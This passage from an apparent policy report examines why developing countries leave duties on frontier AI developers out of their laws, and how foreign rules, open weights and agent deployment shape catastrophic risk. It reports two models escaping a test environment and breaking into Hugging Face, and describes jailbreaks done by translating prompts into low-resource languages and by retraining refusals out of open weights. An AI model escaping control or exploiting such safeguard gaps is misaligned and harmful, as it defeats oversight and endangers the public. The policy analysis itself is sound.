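The companies had already campaigned against a Brazilian bill on online platforms. Agência Pública, an investigative news agency, reported that their lobbyists made hundreds of visits to legislators, hired former president Michel Temer and supported groups that only appeared independent. The agency says they later refined these methods for use against other regulation in Brazil and abroad. Google also put a message against the bill on its Brazilian homepage, which led to a police investigation that officials later dropped. Tech Policy Press's *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* says that the campaign damaged the companies' reputations and that they approached the AI bill differently.

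Despite the lobbying, the Senate's final text kept some provisions that companies might have disliked, including the section on general-purpose AI and a requirement that developers take measures against the production of child sexual abuse images. Much of the reported lobbying concerned the high-risk tier, so it better explains why the bill as a whole became milder than how it treats model developers. Companies may also have welcomed the removal of the duty to mitigate risks, but the opposition said it opposed that duty because of free speech.

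India's technology ministry issued an advisory that required companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the ministry withdrew the requirement after significant pushback from industry. The rule could have blocked a frontier model's release in India even before anyone had found a use for it. But it was also vague and hard to administer, so the ministry may have had its own reasons to drop it.

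Pressure also comes from the US government. Crum writes that since Donald Trump's re-election it has identified closely with the interests of American technology firms and has pushed back against the EU's digital rules. American businesses can ask it to do the same elsewhere each year, when the US Trade Representative invites comments on its list of foreign trade barriers. The National Foreign Trade Council, a US business group, includes entries on Brazil, Chile, Egypt, India, Kenya and many other countries in its *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025). The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, includes measures on AI among the barriers it wants the government to address. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* that the list has long included policies that don't explicitly discriminate.

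The US can back such complaints with tariffs. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative's office (USTR, 2026) said commitments in its new trade agreements were eliminating long-standing barriers. By then the US had signed agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Indonesia and Malaysia, among others, and announced frameworks for agreements with India, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). USTR also lists a Section 301 investigation of Brazil that covers digital trade. Section 301 is a US statute that allows tariffs in response to trade practices the government considers unfair.

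None of this shows that a trade complaint made a legislature drop duties on model developers. That explanation is most plausible for Vietnam, because the same draft gave foreign firms other relief. But a government that wanted foreign investment could have made the same changes without any request from Washington.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has shown that a legislature can resist US trade pressure. On 1 December 2026, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described this pressure growing while a digital competition bill awaited a vote. The Chamber passed the bill within days. According to *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026), the bill now goes to the Senate and could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. Trade pressure therefore cannot fully explain why the AI bill has stalled in the same chamber,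 though deputies may be less willing to resist that pressure over a risk that few voters have raised with them.

### Harms that voters already know

Lawmakers usually start with problems that people have complained about. In June 2026, Brazilian lawmakers advanced a consumer-protection bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI, allow human review of automated decisions and audit for bias (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*). Schwab and colleagues found a similar emphasis. The sector-specific rules in their sample mostly concern finance, online services, crime and elections, and prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

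Many governments also worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers. The Tony Blair Institute wrote that economic growth was the top priority of most political leaders in 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of computing power, skills and local-language tools, and that many governments consider this the more urgent task.

Copyright rules help show whether legislatures leave developers out because they are unwilling to burden them or because they have little interest in model safety. Brazil's AI bill would require developers to pay rights holders, according to Caldero, despite warnings that training would move abroad. Kazakhstan restricts training on copyrighted works if the rights holder has objected. Checking a foreign company's training data is also difficult, and the burden on developers could be considerable, but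 both legislatures were still willing to regulate training to benefit authors and publishers. Those groups are organised and can point to an obvious loss, whereas people who might one day suffer in an engineered epidemic have no comparable association to represent them.

Explaining these laws by lawmakers' priorities risks circular reasoning if those priorities are inferred from the laws themselves. The explanation also can't explain Vietnam's October drafts or the Brazilian Senate's section on systemic risk, both of which went beyond familiar harms. It may explain why such duties are so easily dropped, since reports of the last days before both votes mention other concerns.

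### Deliberate omission and omission by default

Schwab and colleagues found that seventeen of their twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, or a type of it, in at least one document. They infer that the gap reflects a decision not to attach obligations to the concept, rather than ignorance of it. This inference is too strong for some countries, because a definition in a ministry's strategy shows only that somebody in government knew the term, not that legislators considered and rejected duties for model developers.

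A draft that contained a duty, followed by a law that does not, is much better evidence.

| Country | Evidence | Likely kind of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Two drafts had model duties; the law has none | Deliberate |
| India | Ministry withdrew its approval requirement for new AI tools | Deliberate |
| Brazil (bill) | Senate kept a section on general-purpose AI but deleted the duty to mitigate | Deliberate, in part |
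| Kenya (bill) | National strategy defines general-purpose AI; the bill's duties depend on context | Unclear |
| Kazakhstan | Law defines a model as software for "specialized tasks" | Unclear, perhaps by default |
| Peru | 2023 law came before the EU's agreement; no definition of general-purpose AI | Probably by default |

Kazakhstan's definition suggests that its drafters did not have general-purpose models in mind, but they could also have chosen it to keep the law simple. Where a country has no AI law, the lack of duties for model developers mostly follows from that. Some of these governments did make a broader choice about how to regulate AI. ITIF says that South Africa and India decided against rules like the EU Act's and looked to existing and sector-specific law instead.

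A government that never considered duties for model developers might add them once someone proposes a workable text. Vietnam's government has already seen such a text, so a new proposal there would have to address whatever objection defeated the first one.

### Is leaving them out good policy?

ITIF argues that developing countries should reject EU-style AI rules altogether. It says these rules impose high compliance costs on small firms, overstretch poorly funded regulators and help large Western companies, which can afford lawyers. It recommends flexible rules suited to local needs and closer regional cooperation. The funders of ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation, which also campaigns for lighter technology regulation, include companies that would have to comply with duties on model developers, or whose customers would. This funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but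 it does not make it wrong.

Much of ITIF's evidence comes from data-protection law, which applies to a great many ordinary businesses. CEPA's account of why few countries copy the EU Act similarly mentions the cost to start-ups of audits and documentation before they can launch a product. These costs come mainly from the use-based tiers. Duties on frontier developers would fall on a few of the world's richest technology companies, almost none of them local. The argument about small firms is therefore a stronger objection to the use-based rules Peru adopted than to the developer duties it left out.

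ITIF's point about access to products applies more directly to duties on model developers. ITIF says several providers of general-purpose AI have delayed or limited their services in the EU. A developer willing to do that could skip a much smaller market and lose little. Hospitals, schools and software companies there would lose a useful tool, and the country would gain little safety, because the developer would keep selling the same model elsewhere.

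Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues on strategic grounds that countries outside the AI frontier should regulate how people deploy AI. He says their domestic regulation never had more than a marginal influence on how developers build models. In his view, trying to influence developers this way has become counterproductive because the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a matter of sovereignty. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already regulate deployment, and suggest that their rules are a distinct design rather than a failed attempt to regulate models.

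Sector regulators can also act quickly. An expert on Chilean regulation told the researchers about a recommendation on AI transparency from the national consumer agency. Companies resisted it at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The expert thought such agencies keep up with technology better than a legislature, but accepted that regulating this way is less democratic.

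Yet compliance with deployment rules depends on what the model's developer has done. Almada and Radu note that a company that turns a general-purpose system into a product for a specific purpose may be unable to make technical changes to it. Under a law with risk tiers but no duties for model developers, a Peruvian company that sells a hiring tool has to keep records and manage risks for software whose most important component it did not build and may not be able to inspect. Requiring the developer to share information would help that company comply, whether or not it reduced catastrophic risk. Brazil's bill includes such a duty, and Vietnam dropped one along with the rest of its model rules.

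## Do foreign rules on frontier models protect people in countries that have none?

Foreign rules probably give some protection to people in countries that have none. If EU rules lead a developer to train its model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous, and the developer sells the same model in Kenya, Kenyans get the safeguard without a law of their own. But developers can meet many EU and Californian requirements by sending documents to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento, which does much less for people elsewhere. There is little direct evidence on how much protection reaches other countries, partly because the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026.

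People use the term "Brussels effect" for several things. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates EU laws that apply directly to companies abroad, legislatures that copy those laws, and companies that follow them where nobody requires it. Peru's risk tiers are an example of copying. A country that relies on foreign rules for frontier models, by contrast, depends on companies choosing to follow those rules there. Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU market and mostly comply with the Act even at home. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than for earlier digital services.

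### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU Act gives little detail on how developers should evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail, and regulators assume that providers who follow it meet the matching parts of the Act. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, is specific to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

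A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and applies it to each model. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It evaluates the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the protection depends heavily on how closely the AI Office checks them.

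*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples of safety measures. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. It can also limit early access to vetted users, or hold back the model's weights. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. After a serious incident, the developer has two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

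If the California company's tests found that its model could give competent help with a virus, the Code would require the company to add safeguards and judge whether they were good enough before releasing the model. The Brazilian Senate's text would let it release the model after only filing the result.

Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Anthropic and Amazon have also signed, while Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Refusing to sign doesn't release a company from the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Meta still has the Article 55 duties for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU, but has to show compliance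 in another way.

It is hard to tell whether signing has changed what developers do. *MÖVE* compared how much developers disclosed about 39 models and found that signatories disclosed only slightly more overall. They disclosed more about use and deployment (63% against 47%) but less about training and data (45% against 51%). The non-signatories included more developers of open-weight models, who have to explain a model's design so that others can run it. The comparison is weak evidence about safeguards because it measures disclosure rather than safety and dates from before the Commission could enforce the Act.

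The EU has started enforcing its AI Act with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business site Yicai). By November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

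### California's SB 53

Many of the leading frontier developers are in California, whose frontier-model law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The imaginary model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its developer could use another 6.4 × 10^25 on further training before the law applied. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that thresholds like this can fail to cover "reasoning" models, which gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. California's count includes the extra training for such models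 but not the computing they do for users. By January 2027, and every year after, a state agency must recommend whether to update the definition.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk, how they use outside assessors and how they protect the model's weights. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

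The statute doesn't set a level of safety, so a company could in principle publish a weak framework and follow it, although investors, journalists and rivals could read it. Once a company promises a safeguard in its framework, breaking that promise is an offence, and so is making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only large developers and caps fines at $1 million per violation. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million under the 3% rule.

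The law's definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit, so an attack in Lagos would count the same as one in Los Angeles. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, which some countries might consider a significant exception.

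Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. Most of the incidents on the list involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

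### South Korea, New York and China

South Korea's rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations are also in force, but they add little pressure beyond the EU's because their scope is narrow and their fines are small. New York's governor signed a frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

China matters more to many developing countries because its developers release some of the most capable open-weight models. Its main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public in mainland China. The assessments focus more on the content of answers, such as political material, discrimination and infringements of personal rights, than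 on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The Measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer that sold a model only to customers in Africa or Southeast Asia would therefore have no duties under the Measures. If it also sold the model at home, some effects of the rules would reach users abroad. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people who ran it abroad found that it still avoided questions about Tiananmen Square. China's rules had shaped the model's behaviour abroad, but this did not make anyone safer.

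### Do developers sell the same model everywhere?

Schwab and colleagues discuss two writers who disagree about how far EU rules spread. One of them, Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, argues that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it, because its safety measures all apply to the model rather than the products that use it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

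Christoph argues that companies can easily vary their compliance with AI law from country to country. Under the EU's data-protection law, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI company can use the same trained model everywhere and change the documents that accompany it, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else whatever local law requires. The different levels of disclosure add little cost because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

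The two arguments overlap. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because duties to mitigate risk may eventually force changes to the models themselves if the EU specifies those duties early enough. Both arguments are consistent with the view that a safeguard built into a model is more likely to reach users in other countries than a document about the model. They differ mainly on how much of the EU's regime consists of such safeguards, and the Code contains a good deal of both safeguards and documentation.

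| What the developer does | Where it is required or suggested | What it changes | Effect in a country with no such rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes dangerous material from training data | Example in the EU Code | The model's weights | Travels with the model |
| Trains the model to refuse requests | Example in the EU Code | The model's weights | Travels, but others can undo it in open-weight models |
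| Filters questions and answers, or vets users | Examples in the EU Code | The service around the model | Depends on whether the developer uses the same settings there |
| Protects weights from theft | EU Act and Code; part of SB 53 frameworks | The developer's own security | Helps everywhere, since a thief could use a copy anywhere |
| Publishes a safety framework and risk summaries | SB 53 | Public documents | Anyone can read them |
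| Reports on risks or incidents to an authority | EU Act and Code; SB 53 | Documents for a regulator | Little, unless the regulator acts or shares them |

Evaluating a model protects people abroad only if the developer acts on the results. A bad result can lead the developer to change the model or delay it for all its customers. If the result is good, people abroad gain only some reassurance, and only if the developer publishes it.

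Iradukunda's point about cost applies more to some safeguards than to others. To offer a version of the imaginary 400-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, the developer might have to repeat the whole training run. It could make a version that refuses less by training the existing model on another billion tokens, which takes 1/15,000 as much computing. Switching off a filter in one country takes almost none. The developer would still have to test and maintain each version, but computing costs alone would not stop it from selling a service with fewer safeguards outside the EU.

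There are better reasons to expect the same safeguards everywhere. If a developer protected only its European accounts, someone in Europe could avoid the safeguards by disguising their location. The developer would also get the blame if the weaker version helped somebody kill people, whatever the local law required. But safeguards annoy some customers by blocking legitimate work, and a developer competing for those customers has a reason to relax its safeguards wherever it can.

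The protection also depends on the developer selling in the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan open-weight models do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Those models are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Tencent may have had other laws in mind, but a frontier developer could use the same kind of licence. People in Peru or Nigeria could then download a model that nobody had assessed under the Code. Models released before August 2025 could also go unassessed until their compliance deadline in August 2027.

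### Who receives the reports

Under the EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. A Vietnamese or Kenyan ministry has no right to see them. To learn of an incident, it would have to wait for an announcement, ask the developer or have an agreement with the EU.

California's rules are similar, with one possible exception. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours. The law does not limit this to American authorities, so a developer might have to warn the Kenyan police about a danger in Kenya. But the clause also includes the words "as required by law", so it is doubtful that a foreign government could enforce it.

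The statute allows the state to pass ordinary incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary that omits anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A foreign official could learn from the summary that incidents had occurred, but perhaps not which models were involved or whether they were still on sale in the official's country.

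SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if they tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who warned a foreign government about a danger to its country would have to rely on another law for protection.

People outside the EU may be able to use its complaints system. 高 reports that the AI Office has opened one channel for any person or company that suspects a breach within its remit, and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. A Kenyan researcher who found that a model sold in Europe would help with a pathogen could try the first channel. The Office could then investigate, but it would be enforcing EU law, so the complaint would probably have to concern a risk to Europe.

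### Risks outside the EU's market

The EU's duties on model developers concern systemic risks to its own market, but for some catastrophic risks this limit makes little difference to other countries. A virus engineered in Jakarta could reach Paris within days, so a developer can't reduce the risk to Europe by protecting only its European customers. The same is true of a model that escapes its developer's control by copying itself.

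Other harms stay mostly within one country. Suppose the California company's model is unusually good at attacking a type of control system used in Vietnamese power stations but not in European ones. A blackout in Vietnam could kill people in hospitals without significantly affecting the EU market. The developer might still fix the problem, because the general skill of breaking into control systems is dangerous in Europe too, but under the EU's definition it has no clear duty to look for weaknesses that exist only elsewhere. California's definition would cover the blackout if it killed enough people or did enough damage, and if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight.

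Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the two regimes' incident rules and found gaps in both. Neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires reports of near misses. Ten small failures in ten developing countries could therefore go unreported to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, even if together they revealed a dangerous flaw.

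### Safeguards in other languages

A safeguard that works in English can fail in a language with little training text. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages including Zulu, Guarani and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the languages for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have had three years to work on the problem, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

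More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a 2025 joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with institutes from several other countries, including Kenya. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI model that graded the answers, when compared with human reviewers. A developer that relies on automatic grading could therefore miss failures in languages its staff cannot read.

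Neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026 or examined whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. The research is also limited. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), by Yong and others, reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention.

These laws do little to fill this gap. SB 53 makes developers list the languages a model supports, but does not require them to test its safeguards in those languages. Article 55 of the EU Act requires adversarial testing without mentioning languages. A developer that wanted to satisfy the AI Office would naturally start with the EU's official languages. These include English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which cover much of Africa and Latin America, but not Swahili, Hindi, Vietnamese or Hausa.

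For catastrophic misuse, though, a weakness in a model's Zulu safeguards matters in Europe too, because anyone with a translation tool can exploit it, as researchers did in the 2023 experiment. A developer that takes the Code's testing seriously therefore has a reason to check languages that few Europeans speak. It has less reason to check for harms that mainly affect the speakers themselves, such as bad advice to someone in a crisis, or to ensure that its monitoring would detect a dangerous conversation in Hausa.

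### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it loses control of most of the safeguards in the table. Filters on questions and answers remain on the developer's servers, and nobody has to vet the people who download the model. The weights still include the model's training to refuse certain requests, but users can train those refusals away. In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer the political questions the original avoided. The same method can remove a refusal to discuss pathogens.

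Removing dangerous material from the training data may work for longer than adding safeguards after the main training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and others trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that material, far more than the added safeguards could withstand. They could still use dangerous information included in a question. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge.

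A developing country therefore benefits most from foreign rules when they lead a developer to change an open-weight model's training data before release or to keep the weights private. The Code lists both as possible measures but leaves the choice to the developer. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) also finds that the EU's general rules for these models leave loopholes for non-commercial and open-source releases and for fine-tuned versions. The paper does not cover the stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

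### Changes to foreign rules

A government that relies on foreign rules has no say when they change. The California Legislature wrote SB 53 to give way to federal law, so Congress could replace it with something weaker. Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that the success of the EU's Code would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If the EU settled a dispute with an American developer by accepting weaker safeguards, the developer could also weaken them for customers in Kenya, Peru and Vietnam without having to tell regulators there.

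## Does the gap make a catastrophe more likely or more harmful?

In most developing countries, the lack of model duties probably makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely, because one more national law would rarely change how a company in California or Hangzhou trains a model. It could make a catastrophe more harmful, since a government that receives no test results or incident reports has less time to prepare. But nearly all the model duties these countries have drafted would not have covered the two most alarming disclosures of 2026. The lack of binding rules on AI use looks more dangerous, especially where banks, ministries and grid operators use AI agents for real work. Countries that host very large data centres are a special case, because a developer could train a frontier model there.

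### Where companies train and run models, and who uses them

Companies in the United States and China do nearly all frontier training. Schwab and colleagues found no developer in their twenty jurisdictions that had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below it.

The same two countries, the United States and China, have about 90% of the world's high-performance computing, while Africa has less than 1%, according to Qubit Hub's policy brief *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers*. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that almost half of all data centres are in the United States.

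A few developing countries are building on a much larger scale. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That October, Google announced a $15 billion AI data-centre hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. The Malaysian state of Johor has become one of Southeast Asia's main data-centre sites. But countries don't necessarily control the data centres they host. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster.

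Users are much more spread out. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 16.3% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. Together, these figures imply that the Global North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people and a little under a third of the users. The rest of the users live in the Global South, a category that probably includes China. Access is much lower in the poorest countries. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

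Microsoft also estimated that use of the free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Such estimates miss people who download a model's weights and run them on their own computers, so nobody has a good figure for the use of Chinese open-weight models in developing countries.

### A dangerous capability from training abroad

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company would still release the model broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

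A Kenyan law requiring developers to test such models and reduce the risks might have added little, because OpenAI had already trained the model and found the capability, and it had similar duties in the EU. Kenya could have kept Astra off its own market, but that would not have stopped an attacker in another country, or one in Kenya with a foreign account. The law might have done more good by giving Kenya a say in who got early access, since Kenyan banks would also benefit from finding their weaknesses before attackers did.

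A developing country's own law would matter more if foreign rules turned out to be weak. California's and New York's frontier-model laws require disclosure but do not let regulators stop a release or require substantive steps to reduce risk, according to an article in Just Security, a US legal publication. If the EU also stopped enforcing its rules for developers, a law in a large market such as India or Brazil might give them a reason to keep safeguards they would otherwise drop. Several smaller countries acting together might have the same effect. No developing country has tested this, and India withdrew its approval requirement for new AI tools after industry objected.

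Risk tiers based on use do almost nothing about this danger, because a model has the capability before anyone chooses a use for it. There is strong evidence, some of it from the developers themselves, that training can produce dangerous capabilities, but almost no evidence that a developing country's law would prevent them.

### Misuse by someone in the country

A Nigerian law that required the same safeguards as in Europe, along with monitoring in Hausa and Yoruba, could stop some attempts to get help with cyberattacks from hosted chatbots. The developer of a hosted chatbot can filter conversations, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. The law would work best against people with little skill or patience, because a careful attacker would write in English, disguise their location or choose a provider that ignored Nigerian law.

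Such a law would do much less about open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The one with 8 billion takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Once someone has the file, a regulator can't see what they do with it. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects attackers to get near-leading AI by downloading open-weight models, stealing other models or bypassing their safeguards.

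A duty that applied before release could help if it led the developer to keep the weights private, but the developer would have to value the Nigerian market more than releasing the weights. After release, Nigeria would have to rely mainly on its police and criminal law. A use-based AI law adds little, because most of its duties fall on organisations rather than individuals.

In June 2026, intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). These are forecasts, and many of the companies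 sell AI or defences against it. But the developers among them had seen what their unreleased models could do, which is a reason to take their warning seriously.

It is less clear that developing countries face more misuse than others. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that harm from misuse may appear earliest in "middle powers", meaning countries outside the United States and China that still have some influence. He reasons that their governments pay less attention to AI and may adopt defences too late, and that criminals see their rich populations as targets. The first reason applies to much of the developing world, but the second applies far more to rich countries such as the Emirates than to poor ones such as Malawi.

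### AI agents in power, banking and government systems

An AI agent is a system that acts through software, for example by moving money or changing a machine's settings, often with little supervision. If a grid operator's agent misreads a fault and disconnects a city, both the model and how the operator used it contributed to the failure. A regulator can require the operator to test the agent on the local grid, limit what it can do and keep staff who can take over.

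Use-based laws are therefore strongest here, if they cover the right systems. The EU's high-risk tier could cover a grid agent, and Kazakhstan's breakdown test suits one well, but Vietnam's list has no entries on electricity.

Model duties would help in two ways. They could require the developer to give the grid operator information about the model's training, which the operator can't inspect itself. They could also help regulators find a flaw that many companies share, which a regulator that checks one company at a time may overlook. Suppose ten banks use AI agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same week is about one in 40 million. If all ten agents run on the same model and the failures come from a flaw in it, the chance could be as high as 1%. Incident reports to the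 developer, or to one authority, would make such a flaw easier to find before it affected all ten.

Many countries have little oversight of AI in use. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* reports that fewer than one in five governments disclose their own use of AI, and only 28 countries have independent oversight bodies. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) finds that organisations in the Global South deploy AI before anyone evaluates it. Auditing methods exist, and a small number of people can apply them, but nobody requires audits. The paper argues that the institutions best placed to require them are the ones that fund the systems.

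The harms documented in that paper, including those from models that score populations absent from their training data, are serious for the people affected but far from catastrophic. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though such counts also rise when people report more incidents. None of this work describes an agent failure that caused a catastrophe in a developing country. The concern is that organisations are giving agents more important work while oversight remains limited.

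Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* compares this to premature industrialisation, when countries imported factories before they had skilled workers, supply chains and domestic markets. It argues that Africa's greatest risk is joining the AI revolution too early, not missing it. The paper's argument is about productivity, but a similar one applies to safety. A hospital that automates its records before it has reliable staff procedures has nothing to fall back on when the system fails. The same is true of a ministry that gives an AI agent a job it never trained people to do.

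Leicht and Ball (2026) call for the opposite emphasis in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A World Bank report acknowledges that early adopters gain advantages over those who wait, but also that premature investment can waste money that other sectors need. None of the three sources establishes how fast a particular power grid or bank should automate. But a country that follows Leicht and Ball's advice will need binding rules on AI use sooner than one that waits.

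### Training or hosting in a country with lax rules

A developer might try to avoid the rules in Europe or California by training its models in a country that has none. It would gain little if it still wanted European customers, because the EU's duties apply to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Moving would make more sense for a developer that wanted to use a model internally or sell it only in countries without such rules.

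Companies have already moved training abroad to get advanced American chips that US export controls kept out of China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. So companies can move training when a rule is burdensome enough. But documenting and testing a model is much less of a burden than going without chips, and there is no good evidence that any frontier developer has moved training to avoid documentation or testing requirements.

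The sites are becoming large enough to matter. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, 200 megawatts can power 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the speed assumed in the earlier example, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. The first phase of a project like Abu Dhabi's could therefore train a model up to California's threshold in a month.

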